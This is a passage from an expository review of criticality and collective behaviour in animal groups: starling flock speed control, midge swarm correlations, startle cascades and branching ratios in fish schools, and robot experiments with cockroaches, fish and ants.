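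Cavagna, Culla and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal speed confinement resolves the conflict between correlation and control*, found that small flocks reveal the problem most clearly. In three dimensions, there are more ways to fly fast than slowly, because arrows of length s end on a sphere whose area is proportional to s². When birds match one another closely but control their own speed weakly, random disturbances therefore tend to speed up the whole flock. Its most likely speed is

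s = (v₀/2)[1 + √(1 + 4T/(Ngv₀²))]

where v₀ is the birds' preferred speed, N the number of birds and T now the strength of the noise. Suppose that v₀ is 12 m per second and T/(gv₀²) is 200. A flock of 1,000 birds would fly at about 14 m per second, but a flock of 10 would fly at 60. In the real data, which included flocks of between 10 and about 3,000 birds, mean speed was typically about 12 m per second and did not depend on flock size.

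Raising g would slow the small flocks down but shorten the correlations in the large ones. The researchers therefore replaced the penalty for deviating from the preferred speed:

old penalty: g(s − v₀)²

new penalty: λ(s² − v₀²)⁴/v₀⁶

Here s is the speed of a single bird and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. The new rule is called marginal speed control. Doubling the deviation of a bird's speed from v₀ doubles the pull back towards v₀ under the old rule, but makes it about eight times as strong under the new rule if the deviation is small. Birds can therefore copy their neighbours' small changes in speed almost freely, but not large ones. Simulated flocks that followed the new rule reproduced both the scale-free correlations and the steady mean speed. They also matched the spread of individual speeds in flocks of three different sizes.

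Cavagna and colleagues argue that starling flocks are far too ordered to be near the usual boundary between order and disorder, since Φ is typically above 0.9. Their new theory instead places flocks near a different critical point, where the noise is zero. Lower noise makes the flock more ordered and also lengthens its speed correlations, so birds that follow one another accurately get closer to this point without any fine-tuning.

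The simulations' success is good evidence against the old rule but weaker evidence for this particular replacement. The researchers chose the simplest penalty that would work and accept that others might work too. Their 2018 paper also leaves open the possibility that the birds' constant movement produces the speed correlations without any special control of speed.

### Midges that are correlated but not aligned

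Male midges gather at dusk above landmarks such as puddles and wait for females. Each seems to fly at random around the landmark, and some biologists have suggested that the males do not interact. Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues tested this in *Collective behaviour without collective order in wild swarms of midges* (2013) by filming swarms of about 100 to 600 midges in the parks of Rome with three synchronised cameras.

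The swarms had little overall order, with Φ averaging 0.21, compared with 0.97 in starling flocks. The researchers then subtracted any movement, rotation or expansion of the whole swarm and calculated C(r) from the remaining motion. The correlation crossed zero at about 19 cm on average, roughly four times the distance between nearest neighbours.

They estimated the susceptibility from the total correlation within this distance:

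χ = (1/N) Σ φᵢ · φⱼ, over all pairs i ≠ j closer than r₀

φᵢ is the midge's fluctuation divided by the typical size of a fluctuation in the swarm. If each midge has a correlation of 0.5 with 20 others within range, χ is 10. In a simulated swarm whose members were drawn to a landmark but ignored one another, χ was about 0.15. In real swarms it was up to 100 times larger. Attanasi and colleagues note that calling χ a susceptibility is not strictly correct, because nobody has measured how the total correlation in an animal group relates to its response. The link holds in a maximum-entropy model if the distribution of velocities does not change over time.

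χ was larger in denser swarms, as it would be if midges responded to others within a fixed distance. The researchers compared this with the Vicsek model, to which they added a pull towards a landmark. Just below the density at which the simulated swarm became ordered, it was disordered but strongly correlated, like the real swarms. However, the real swarms were all on the disordered side, so the researchers had to estimate the position of the transition without observing it. They call this "a risky business".

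### The wind as an alternative

Wild midges share disturbances, such as a gust of wind that could move many of them in the same direction, but the simulated midges that ignored one another did not. Subtracting the movement of the whole swarm removes the effect of a gust that carries every midge equally, but not the effect of one that hits only one side of the swarm.

Experiments on laboratory swarms partly support this objection. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo (2026) report in *Collective animal motion* that correlations in undisturbed laboratory swarms extend only about three midge lengths. When van der Vaart and colleagues disturbed such swarms from outside, long-range correlations appeared. They also simulated midges that did not interact but were all attracted to the same point. When they moved that point, the simulated midges showed correlations like those in wild swarms, and χ grew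 in proportion to the number of midges.

Bonilla and González-Albaladejo reply that a shared disturbance can produce long-range correlations without making a swarm critical. They also object that van der Vaart and colleagues used the swarm's radius in place of the correlation length when they studied how correlations change over time. A swarm gets larger when more midges join it, even if their movements are uncorrelated. These objections are a good reason not to call the disturbed laboratory swarms critical, but they do not establish that correlations in wild swarms come from interactions between midges.

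Gusts could also produce the dependence on density, because a gust of a given width would contain more midges in a denser swarm. A better clue is that, across the three species Attanasi and colleagues filmed, χ was much more closely related to the distance between midges in body lengths than to the distance in centimetres. This makes sense if larger midges sense one another from further away, whereas the width of a gust should not depend on the size of a midge. Comparing swarms of the same species and density on still and windy evenings would be a more direct test.

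### Comparing the exponents

Later field studies tested finite-size scaling in midges, with the average distance between neighbours in body lengths, x, in place of temperature. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo summarise the results as

ξ ∝ (x − x_c)^(−ν), with ν = 0.35 ± 0.10

χ ∝ (x − x_c)^(−γ), with γ = 0.9 ± 0.2

The estimated critical spacing x_c is about 12.5 body lengths. At the central values, doubling a swarm's width would multiply χ by 2^(0.9/0.35), or about six, and shrink the distance from the critical spacing to about a seventh of what it was.

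Dynamic scaling extends this test to time. Near a critical point, larger patches should also last longer, with a correlation time τ that follows

τ ∝ ξᶻ

The estimate of z is 1.16 ± 0.12 or 1.37 ± 0.11, depending on how researchers fit the line. If dynamic scaling held completely, the correlation curves for all swarms would overlap when plotted against t/ξᶻ, where t is time. The midge curves overlap only at short times.

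Exponents are useful for comparing theories because, near a critical point, they usually depend on a few broad features of a system and not on its details. The main candidates give these values:

| | ν | γ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild swarms | 0.35 ± 0.10 | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.16 ± 0.12 or 1.37 ± 0.11 |
| Alignment with inertia | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Alignment with an equal pull to the centre from all sides | 0.44 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.01 |
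| Alignment with a weaker vertical pull | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.17 | 1.16 ± 0.07 |
| No interaction, shared disturbance | Not calculated | Not calculated | 1 |

In the model with inertia, a midge takes time to change direction. Physicists calculated the model's exponents with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly coarse-grains a model to find which features matter at large scales. The predicted z agrees well with the higher of the two estimates, but the predicted ν is about twice the measured value. The model also predicts that the curves overlap at all times.

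Two models add a pull towards the swarm's centre to the Vicsek model. Their critical point lies where the pull vanishes in an infinitely large swarm, at a boundary between chaotic and non-chaotic motion, rather than where midges begin to align. Both models reproduce the partial overlap of the curves, and the version with a weaker vertical pull, which makes the swarm taller than it is wide, matches all three exponents.

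That match is weaker evidence than it looks. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo developed this model after the measurements were known, and made the vertical pull half as strong because one published image showed a swarm twice as tall as it was wide. Their value for z averages two estimates, 1.26 and 1.06. The model also does not explain why correlations are so short in undisturbed laboratory swarms.

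The midge measurements cover a narrow range of swarm sizes. The wild swarms contained between 69 and 781 midges, so at equal density the largest would be only about 2.2 times as wide as the smallest. Bonilla and González-Albaladejo cite a standard under which a power law must hold over at least a hundredfold range. The swarms also included several species and were recorded on different days over many years, so differences between species or days could affect the fitted exponents. The midge data are consistent with a nearby critical point, but they do not yet establish which one.

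### Does being critical help?

Even if flocks are critical, they may not benefit from it. Cavagna and colleagues suggested in the 2009 study that scale-free correlations help starlings respond to a falcon as a group. One objection is that signals can travel much further than the correlation length, as sound does in air. They reply that a wave of alarm would alert distant birds to danger without showing them where to fly, whereas a bird that copies a change of heading is already moving away from the predator. This makes a benefit plausible, but they did not measure whether birds in more strongly correlated flocks escaped more often.

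Simulations offer some support. The 2022 study of speed control cites work by Hemelrijk and Hildenbrandt in which simulated flocks needed scale-free correlations to stay together when disturbed. But the range of correlation may depend on cohesion. In *Self-reorganization and Information Transfer in Massive Schools of Fish*, scale-free correlations broke down when simulated schools split up and reassembled.

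Like the macaque group, a highly susceptible flock would be easier to disrupt, and might respond as strongly to a harmless pigeon as to a falcon. Susceptibility measures the size of a response, not whether it is correct. The recordings of starlings and midges do not relate the group's movements to a known danger or any other input, so they cannot show that the group computes anything about its surroundings. The benefit of high susceptibility to a midge swarm is even less clear, since the males gather to attract females.

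Bialek and colleagues acknowledge that there has been more speculation than direct evidence about the advantages of criticality. A more direct test would be to film falcon attacks on flocks of similar size and density and check whether the flocks with longer speed correlations before the attack lose fewer birds.

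## How alarm spreads through a fish school

When a golden shiner is startled, it bends its body and darts away. Its neighbours may then do the same, followed by their own neighbours, in a cascade that crosses the whole school or stops after one or two fish. These cascades are useful for studying collective computation because each fish's response is abrupt enough to time precisely, and because the school can be wrong, either by fleeing when there is no predator or by staying when there is one. The recordings of starlings and midges gave no comparable way to identify errors.

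### What each fish can see

If alarm spreads by sight, it can only reach a fish that sees another one startle. Researchers use overhead video to work out which fish could see which. Software tracks the position and posture of every fish and estimates where its eyes are. It then draws rays from each eye until they hit another fish or leave the school, retracing the paths of light to the retina. The angle covered by the rays that hit a neighbour is that neighbour's angular area, or how big it looks. A 5 cm fish seen side-on from 20 cm away covers about 14°, or about half that if another fish hides its front half.

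The result is a network with a link to each fish from every neighbour it can see. In the simplest version, a link exists if the neighbour's angular area is above a threshold. In a more detailed version, each link is weighted by the probability that the fish will respond if that neighbour startles. A link can be stronger in one direction than in the other. If fish A is side-on to fish B while B points straight at A, A looks larger to B than B does to A.

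Strandburg-Peshkin, Twomey and colleagues (2013), in *Visual sensory networks and effective information transfer in animal groups*, tested whether visual networks predict behaviour better than distance does. They trained some golden shiners to swim towards a stimulus and put them in groups of 70 with untrained fish. In 25 events, they recorded when each fish accelerated towards the stimulus. In each of their models, an untrained fish's chance of responding depended on the fraction of its neighbours that had already responded. The models differed in whether they used metric, topological, visual or Voronoi neighbourhoods. A fish's Voronoi neighbours are the fish in adjoining cells when the water is divided so that each cell contains the points closest to one fish.

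The visual model explained the response times best, and the Voronoi model came second, ahead of the metric and topological ones. This is good evidence that shiners follow the neighbours they can see, but the fish were heading for a target, not fleeing. Starlings may follow a different rule, so this result does not contradict the evidence that they respond to a fixed number of neighbours.

### Two schools with a gap between them

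Fish can also sense one another with the lateral line, an organ that detects water movement. According to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Revealing the structure of sensory interaction networks in animal groups*, golden shiners stop schooling in low light, but disabling their lateral lines has very little effect. The lateral line may matter more when fish speed up. *The Lateral Line Facilitates Rapid Responses in Accelerating Fish Schools* reports that neighbours' movements shared more information during acceleration when the organ was working, though the effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). A startle is an extreme acceleration, so evidence from ordinary schooling may understate the lateral line's role in spreading alarm.

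De Lamo, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Phase synchronization of fish schools through spatial gaps*, ruled out water movement as the link between two schools of black neon tetras. They put the schools at opposite ends of a square tank, behind transparent walls with a water-filled gap of 4 to 40 cm between them. Each school mostly swam back and forth along its wall, so its heading kept switching between two opposite directions. The researchers measured how well the schools matched with

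R = ⟨cos(θ₁ − θ₂)⟩

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two schools' headings and the angle brackets mean an average over time. R is 1 if the schools always swim in the same direction and 0 if they match half the time and oppose each other the other half. It was about 0.8 when the schools were closest and fell smoothly towards 0 as the gap widened.

To estimate the strength of the visual link, de Lamo and colleagues fitted a model in which each school pulls the other's heading towards its own. The strength λ declined with the width of the gap, d, as

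λ = 2.41 exp[−(d/4.9 cm)^0.44]

This gives 0.97 at 4 cm and 0.19 at 40 cm, so the influence falls to about a fifth when the gap is ten times as wide. The fish within each school were typically 5.5 cm from their nearest neighbours, so schools influenced each other over much longer distances than that.

An opaque wall served as a control. Both schools were in the same room, where a noise could have made them turn together, but their headings were unrelated when they couldn't see each other. The control also revealed a bias in the standard estimate of mutual information between the two headings, which was 0.46 nats (about 0.66 bits) even with the opaque wall in place. This bias arises because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. To correct for it, the researchers shifted one school's record in time, recalculated the mutual information, and subtracted the result from the original estimate.

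The experiment shows that sight is enough for one school to affect another's direction. It provides less evidence about exactly how the effect fades, because the schools had 10 fish when there was a gap and 20 when a single wall separated them, and because the four replicates for each condition were segments of longer recordings. The experiment doesn't show whether a startle would cross the gap, but the same tank could help answer that.

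### Startles that begin with one fish

Many fish in a school can see an attacking predator at once, and those further away tend to respond later. Their responses would therefore spread outwards like a wave even if the fish ignored one another, which makes it hard to tell whether alarm is passing between them. In *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups allows prediction* (2015), Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues avoided this problem by studying startles with no apparent cause. They filmed schools of about 150 juvenile golden shiners in water about 5 cm deep and analysed 138 spontaneous startles.

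An individual shiner startled spontaneously about once every 3.3 hours, so a school of 150 would produce a spontaneous startle about every 79 seconds. The chance that another fish startles independently within any one-second period is therefore about 1.3%, so when several fish startle in quick succession, nearly all of them must be responding to others. The waves of startling travelled at about twice the top speed of any fish and slowed as they spread.

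Rosenthal and colleagues first asked what distinguished the first fish to respond. A fish that could not see the initiator was unlikely to respond, however close it was. Among those that could, the two best predictors were distance and how large the initiator looked compared with other visible neighbours. The fitted probability of a response was

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−0.302 + 1.421 ln d + 0.126A])

where d is the distance between the two fish, and A is 1 if the initiator looks larger than any other neighbour, 2 if it looks second-largest, and so on. If the logarithm is natural, as written here, doubling the distance reduces the odds of a response by about 63%, and moving the initiator five places down the ranking reduces them by about 47%. The rank probably matters because an initiator that looks small competes with many larger-looking fish that have not moved.

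The researchers used these probabilities as the weights of a network for the whole school just before each startle. Initiators set off larger cascades on average when they had a higher clustering coefficient, which measures how strongly a fish's neighbours are linked to one another. The initiator's own speed and sharpness of turn made no difference, and initiators in central positions in the network were not especially influential.

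We would expect the opposite from a disease that spreads through single contacts. If an infected person's friends mostly know one another, the disease keeps reaching people who already have it. Such overlap can help alarm spread if a fish needs to see several others startle before it responds.

Rosenthal and colleagues simulated cascades on the reconstructed networks to compare three ways alarm could spread. In simple contagion, each startled neighbour has a separate chance of triggering a response. In numerical contagion, the response depends on how many neighbours have startled, and in fractional contagion it depends on what fraction have. Fractional contagion best matched the sizes of the real cascades and which fish took part.

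It also explains why fish at the front and sides of a school were the most influential and the most easily influenced. Suppose a fish responds once a fifth of the neighbours it sees have startled. A fish at the edge that sees only five neighbours will then respond to one startle, while a fish in the middle that sees 20 needs four. Fish at the edge also have the best view out of the school, so the fish most likely to spot a predator are well placed to spread the alarm.

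Links between a fish's neighbours can therefore help an alarm spread but make it harder to combine separate observations. Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues found that a fish's neighbours are less often linked to one another in visual networks than in metric or topological networks with the same average number of neighbours. They expect each neighbour in a visual network to provide more new information, which is useful when fish combine separate observations. An alarm, however, spreads more effectively when several neighbours repeat the same signal than when each gives a different one. The repetition also makes a false alarm more convincing.

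### The branching ratio

Researchers often summarise a cascade with the branching ratio b, which is the mean number of responses that each response triggers. This is the same quantity as R in the earlier example of fights that draw in more monkeys. One startled fish triggers b responses on average, these trigger b² more, and so on, so if b is less than 1 the mean cascade size is

1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

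The mean cascade size is 2 at b = 0.5, 10 at b = 0.9 and 100 at b = 0.99. Cascades with b below 1 are called subcritical. The critical point is b = 1, where the mean size would be infinite in an infinitely large school. Above 1, some cascades in such a school would never stop.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of b from a recording. If 100 initiators set off cascades that involve 250 fish in all, the mean size is 2.5 and b is 1 − 1/2.5, or 0.6. This estimate is too high if some fish responded to the original disturbance rather than to one another. The same overestimate can occur when AI agents in a discussion all react to the same prompt.

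An average can also hide large differences between cascades. If the number of responses each fish triggers follows a Poisson distribution, cascades at b = 0.9 have a mean size of 10 but a standard deviation of 30. Most are tiny and a few are very large. Under fractional contagion, b itself varies with how many fish have already startled and how many neighbours each fish can see.

### What alarm substance changes

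When a predator injures a fish, the damaged skin releases a chemical called alarm substance, which other fish can detect. In *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups*, Sosna, Twomey and colleagues (2019) used it to make golden shiners behave as if a predator were near. The fish became more likely to start an alarm, and alarms became more likely to spread.

The spread could have increased because each fish became quicker to respond to its neighbours or because the fish moved closer together. Sosna and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the closer spacing, which changed the network of who can influence whom. Princeton University's *Get moving! The mystery of animal group behavior* (2019) explains that shiners bunch up when they sense a threat. Bunching makes the next startle more likely to become a cascade, though it does not set one off by itself.

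The researchers used a model of contagion to separate the two explanations. Wu, Zheng and Romanczuk (2024), in *Escape cascades as a behavioral contagion process with adaptive network dynamics*, describe a version of it for schools of 40, the number of fish in the experiment. Each startled fish sends small "doses" of alarm to the fish that can see it, at a rate proportional to the weight of the link:

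w = 1 / (1 + exp[0.271 + 2.737 ln l])

where l is the distance between the two fish in body lengths, again taking the logarithm as natural. A fish adds up the doses, slowly forgets them, and startles if the total exceeds its threshold.

In this model, a fish stays alarmed for one second and sends a total dose of roughly w in that time. The dose is about 0.43 at a distance of one body length and about 0.10 at two. With a threshold of 0.18, one startled neighbour one body length away is typically enough to alarm a fish, but it takes two neighbours at twice that distance.

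Wu and colleagues looked for the threshold at which cascade sizes vary most, because this marks the boundary between small and large cascades in a school of limited size. This threshold rose with density, from 0.035 at a density of 0.1 fish per square body length to 0.07 at a density of 0.18 and 0.18 at a density of 0.4. Fish with a threshold of 0.1 would therefore produce mostly small cascades at the two lower densities and mostly large ones at the highest, even though no fish would be more sensitive.

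Wu and colleagues also let the fish move during a cascade. Earlier models had kept them in place because alarm spreads faster than fish swim, which is a reasonable simplification for short cascades. In the simulations, how far alarm spread depended on how the fish fled as well as on their spacing before the startle. Alarm usually spread less far when fish fled faster, and it spread further when the first fish fled towards the centre of the school than when it fled outwards.

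The case for spacing is strong for shiners, but other species may differ. *Collective order and group structure of shoaling fish subject to differing risk-level treatments with a sympatric predator* summarises an earlier study of X-ray tetras. In that study, alarm cues also drew the fish closer together, but apparently changed how they responded to their neighbours' ordinary movements too. Confining a calm school of shiners to a smaller area could test the shiner result, because it would bring the fish closer together without alarming them.

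### Subcritical startles and near-critical turns

In *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021) conclude that startle cascades stay below the critical point. In *Critical density in collective escape waves in fish*, Poel and Daniels report that schools move closer to or further from this point by adjusting their density as the perceived risk changes. Their simulations and data suggest that a school would be most sensitive at the critical point but does not reach it.

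Other studies place fish schools much closer to criticality. *Scale-free behavioral cascades and effective leadership in schooling fish* (Múgica, Torrents and colleagues, 2022) examined cascades during ordinary swimming. De Lamo, Miguel and Pastor-Satorras review this work, to which two of them contributed, in *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026). They describe "turning avalanches", in which one fish's change of direction spreads to others. The sizes and durations of these avalanches are scale-free, and each avalanche tends to have aftershocks that become rarer with time, as after an earthquake. De Lamo and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of near-critical behaviour.

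According to Cell Press' *When a school of fish performs a Mexican wave, it saves lives*, hundreds of thousands of sulphur mollies, small fish that live in Mexican springs, dive in repeated waves that help protect them from birds, at densities of up to 4,000 fish per square metre. In 2023, Luis Gómez-Nava and colleagues found that their model matched these dives best at a critical point between low and high diving activity. In 2025, Guozheng Lin and colleagues reported that rummy-nose tetras under stress moved their school into a critical state by adjusting how strongly they interacted. In the shiner experiment, by contrast, risk mainly changed the spacing between fish.

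| Fish | What spread or changed | Evidence used to judge criticality | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden shiners | Startles | Position in a contagion model | Subcritical |
| Black neon tetras | Turns | Scale-free sizes and durations | Near-critical |
| Sulphur mollies | Dives | Position in a model of diving activity | Apparently critical |
| Rummy-nose tetras | Alignment and other measures of the school's state | Position in a model of schooling | Critical under stress |

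Part of the disagreement probably comes from how criticality is defined. Near the critical point of a simple branching process, the probability that a cascade has size s is roughly proportional to s^(−3/2), a scale-free pattern. But a subcritical process can look very similar in a small school. If the number of responses each fish triggers follows a Poisson distribution with mean b, a cascade of exactly 40 fish is only about 10% less likely at b = 0.9 than at b = 1. A researcher would need very many cascades to detect this difference, and pooling schools with different values of b could hide it. The golden shiners' startle cascades also varied widely in size, so a broad range of sizes is not enough to establish criticality.

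Different criteria can also give conflicting results within a single model. At the threshold where Wu and colleagues found the greatest variation, about half the cascades stayed small and the other half reached most of the school, with few in between. The model was at its boundary between small and large cascades, but the distribution of cascade sizes was not scale-free.

A third criterion is based on the alignment of the whole school. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) apply it to a drone swarm in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*. They place the critical region where the order parameter, which measures alignment, fluctuates most. In a fish school, this would be the boundary between swimming in different directions and swimming in the same direction. A school could be close to that boundary while its startles still die out after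 two fish, because copying a turn and fleeing are different responses.

The kind of event may therefore matter as much as the definition. A fish that wrongly copies a small turn can soon correct it, whereas one that wrongly flees has wasted energy and perhaps left its food. Turns would plausibly spread more easily than startles. Researchers could test this by recording both in the same school and applying the same criteria to each.

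The effect of species is harder to judge, since each row of the table describes a different species and a different event. Mollies may benefit from greater sensitivity because birds attack them often. Their shoals are also thousands of times larger than the laboratory schools, which makes a critical point easier to recognise but makes comparison with those schools less direct.

### False alarms and missed attacks

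Rosenthal and colleagues found no sign that shiners respond differently to a neighbour's spontaneous startle than to one caused by a sudden disturbance. A shiner that waited to find out whether its neighbour had seen a real predator might wait too long to escape, and predators kill many juvenile shiners. But because shiners respond quickly, the school sometimes flees when there is no threat. In other animal groups, false alarms are often a large proportion of all alarms.

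A school can partly distinguish real danger from a mistake if an attack startles several fish at once. In *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups* (2014), a small percentage of the fish detected a simulated attack, and in most trials the escape wave spread through the entire group. This is consistent with the finding that spontaneous startles are subcritical, because several initiators give other fish more startles to react to.

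Companions can also strengthen the response of fish that see the danger themselves. *Neuronal detection of social actions directs collective escape behaviour* describes tests in which the tiny fish *Danionella cerebrum* saw a dark sphere approaching on a screen. Fish in groups of four sped up by about 17 mm per second, while fish on their own sped up by 6 mm per second.

Poel and Daniels attribute subcritical startles to a trade-off between responding to real threats and ignoring false ones. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a false alarm startles one fish in a school of 40 and an attack startles five. Each initiator sets off a cascade that averages 1/(1 − b) fish, up to the size of the school. Every fish that fails to flee an attack loses 20 units, and every fish that flees for no reason loses 1.

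| b | Fish that flee a false alarm | Fish that flee an attack | School's average loss if 1 alarm in 10 is real | School's average loss if 1 alarm in 1,000 is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 70.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 61.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.875 | 8 | 40 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40 | 18.0 | 20.0 |

When one alarm in ten is real, the school does best at b = 0.875, where an attack is just enough to empty the area and a false alarm moves only a fifth of the fish. Raising b further saves no more fish and makes false alarms larger. When only one alarm in a thousand is real, the fish do best by ignoring one another's startles. A school that bunches up when it senses danger and spreads out again afterwards adjusts b in the right direction.

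The calculation leaves out chance, so it exaggerates how well a school can tell attacks from false alarms. With chance included, some attacks would alarm only part of the school even at b = 0.875, and some false alarms would reach all of it. The calculation also assumes that several fish see the predator at the same time. If only one fish at the edge sees it, its startle looks the same to the others as a false alarm, and in a subcritical school most of them will stay where they are.

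## What robots, decoys and removals reveal

In the earlier example of the hidden light, one animal seemed to lead another, but both were only following the light. Researchers can rule out a shared cue like this by controlling one member of the group and seeing whether the others behave differently.

Suppose a robot takes the first animal's place and tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right. If the other animal copies its neighbour, it will match every turn a step later, and the transfer entropy from robot to animal will be 1 bit. If it follows the light, it will match only half the turns, and the transfer entropy will be 0. Nothing in the tank affects the coin, so a hidden cue can't make the animal match the robot more often than chance.

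The transfer entropy will also be 0 if the animal copies its own kind but ignores robots. So a match is strong evidence of influence, but a mismatch is only weak evidence against it until researchers have shown that the animals accept the robot.

In *Swimming with robots*, a review of robotic fish, Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues (2026) point out that robots are good for showing that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Disabling or removing something can show that it is necessary.

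### Robots among cockroaches

American cockroaches rest together in dark places. Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007), in *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, put groups of 16 in an arena one metre across with two shelters, and recorded where they had settled after three hours. The cockroaches entered a darker and a lighter shelter equally often but left the darker one slightly less readily. They also stayed longer in company. A cockroach alone under the lighter shelter left after about 15 seconds on average, while one in a group of six stayed for more than five minutes. The researchers described this with

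Q = θ / (1 + ρ[(x + r)/S]²)

Here Q is the rate per second at which a cockroach leaves, and x and r are the numbers of cockroaches and robots under the shelter. S is the number of cockroaches that fit there (30), ρ is the strength of the social influence (about 4,200), and θ is 0.44 for the darker shelter and 0.54 for the lighter one. Because the social influence is so strong, a small difference in θ can determine where the whole group ends up.

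Adding r to x assumes that a robot counts as one cockroach. The robots were small wheeled boxes, which the researchers wrapped in paper carrying scent from male cockroaches. Contacts between two cockroaches lasted 9.5 seconds on average, contacts with a scented robot 7.5 seconds, and contacts with an unscented robot 2.5 seconds. This is reasonable evidence that the cockroaches accepted the scented robots, although it includes only 24 contacts with them.

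The researchers then replaced four of the 16 cockroaches with scented robots that preferred the lighter shelter. The robots followed the same kind of rule as the cockroaches, so they also stayed longer when they had company. There were 30 trials with robots and 30 without, and about three-quarters of each ended in a clear choice. In those trials, groups without robots chose the lighter shelter 27% of the time (6 of 22), and mixed groups chose it 61% of the time (apparently 14 of 23).

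The robots and cockroaches must have influenced each other in the main experiment. In 39% of the trials with a clear choice, the robots ended up under the darker shelter with the cockroaches, even though they were programmed to prefer the lighter one. If the robots had acted only as bait, they would not have moved. Their scent does seem to have attracted cockroaches, though. In a separate test, Halloy and colleagues placed a motionless scented robot under one shelter and an unscented one under the other, and in about two-thirds of 24 trials, at least 80% of the cockroaches gathered with the scented robot.

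The experiment leaves two other questions open. Replacing four cockroaches also removed four animals that preferred the dark, so even robots with no preference might have weakened the group's choice. A mixed group with such robots would have been a useful control. The robots also had stronger preferences than the cockroaches. Other things being equal, a robot left the darker shelter 2.7 times as readily as the lighter one, while a cockroach left the lighter shelter only about 1.2 times as readily as the darker one. The experiment shows that a strongly biased minority can change the group's choice, but four cockroaches that preferred the lighter shelter might not have the same effect.

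### Robotic fish with and without feedback

An open-loop robot follows a fixed programme whatever the animals do, whereas a closed-loop robot adjusts to them. Open-loop robots, like the virtual locusts, are suited to studying how animals respond to a particular movement. Closed-loop robots, which can test whether it matters that a companion responds, are less common. Ijspeert and colleagues classified only 31% of 103 papers on interactions between robots and fish as closed-loop.

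In *Collective Response of Zebrafish Shoals to a Free-Swimming Robotic Fish*, Butail, Bartolini and Porfiri (2013) put a robot with the colouring and proportions of a fertile female among groups of zebrafish. A tracking system steered the robot in circles, apparently without adapting its course to the fish. When the researchers made the robot swim faster by speeding up its tail beat, the zebrafish spread further apart, up to a certain speed. This suggests that the robot's speed affected the group, but a faster tail also disturbs the water more, and the fish may have responded to that.

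The zebrafish also swam more slowly when the robot was present. Frightened fish tend to freeze more often, and these fish did not, but they may still have been wary of an unfamiliar object. If so, their spacing shows how zebrafish behave around such an object, which may differ from how they behave around a fast companion.

*Socially competent robots* (Landgraf, Moenck and colleagues, 2020) used a closed-loop robot to test whether a leader does better if it responds to its follower. The robot was a plastic guppy moved by a magnet under the tank, and it began by approaching a live guppy. Once the live fish had stayed within 12 cm for two seconds, the robot swam off along the wall. If the fish fell more than 28 cm behind, the robot came back and tried again.

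A number called carefulness controlled how the robot approached a fish. At 0, the robot headed straight for the fish at 30 cm per second, and at 1 it approached from an angle at 8 cm per second. The responsive robot became more careful when a fish avoided it and less careful when the fish did not. One control robot kept its carefulness at 0.53, the responsive robot's average in earlier trials. The other picked values at random from the range that the responsive robot had used. Both control robots were also closed-loop, because they had to find the fish, but they did not adjust their carefulness in response to avoidance.

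| Comparison | Average time followed per episode, responsive vs control | Approaches per trial, responsive vs control |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed carefulness | 53.4 s vs 3.1 s | 7 vs 26 |
| Random carefulness | 24.4 s vs 7.2 s | 14.5 vs 23 |

The figures are medians across trials. The differences between the responsive and fixed robots were statistically significant, but the responsive robot also moved more slowly, at about 5.0 cm per second compared with 7.2 for the fixed robot, so the guppies may simply have preferred a slow leader. The responsive and random robots moved at similar speeds, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

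Landgraf and colleagues also reversed the rule, so that the robot became bolder when a fish avoided it. This robot led about as well as the responsive one. Most guppies were attracted to it at first, which made it so careful that it barely approached them. The researchers left this robot out of the main comparison because they could not control for its speed, but its performance suggests that a cautious approach may matter more than an appropriate response. Maxeiner (2023), the journal version of the study, still concludes that responsive robots are better leaders, which the data make plausible but do not establish.

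The problem with speed is typical of closed-loop experiments. A shy fish makes the responsive robot slow down, so comparing slow and fast robots is partly comparing shy and bold fish. One remedy would be to record the robot's movements with one guppy and replay them to another. The robot would then no longer respond to what the second guppy did.

A robot can also help researchers study the live animal's own traits. Tracking and simulations in *Consistent Individual Differences Drive Collective Behavior and Group Functioning of Schooling Fish* suggest that faster fish end up at the front of a group, where they are more likely to lead. But in a real group, each fish's speed also depends on its companions. Pairing each guppy with a robot that copies it and has no preferred speed or direction largely avoids this problem. Faster guppies led the robot more strongly, and their pairs were less cohesive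 but better aligned.

### A mechanical leader for ants

The claim that animal groups are most responsive near a critical point had mostly relied on correlations and models. In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025), Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues measured this response directly by pushing on loads that ants were carrying.

Longhorn crazy ants carry large pieces of food home together. Ants that have just joined tend to know the way to the nest and pull towards it, while the others mostly go along with the load's current motion. Researchers offered ants silicone rings coated with cat food and attached each ring to a rod that turned around a fixed hinge, so the load could only swing along a circle. They used rings of four sizes to vary the number of carriers, which averaged 3, 18, 34 and 54 ants.

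The smallest groups moved the load erratically. Large groups swung it steadily back and forth, and its velocity clustered around two values, one for each direction. The motion changed from erratic to steady at roughly the second group size.

A robotic arm followed the load without touching it, then gave it a short push as it passed the point nearest the nest. The push always opposed the load's motion. The robot used feedback to keep out of the ants' way and time each push, but the push itself followed a set programme. To compare group sizes, the researchers used pushes of about 0.3 millinewtons, equivalent to the pull of two or three ants. They measured

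χ = |⟨θ with push⟩ − ⟨θ without push⟩|

where θ is the load's angle five seconds after the push ended, averaged over trials. The trials without a push served as the control. The response χ was largest for groups of about 18 ants and fell steeply in larger ones. Groups of three responded at once but soon changed direction again, while the largest groups usually carried on as before.

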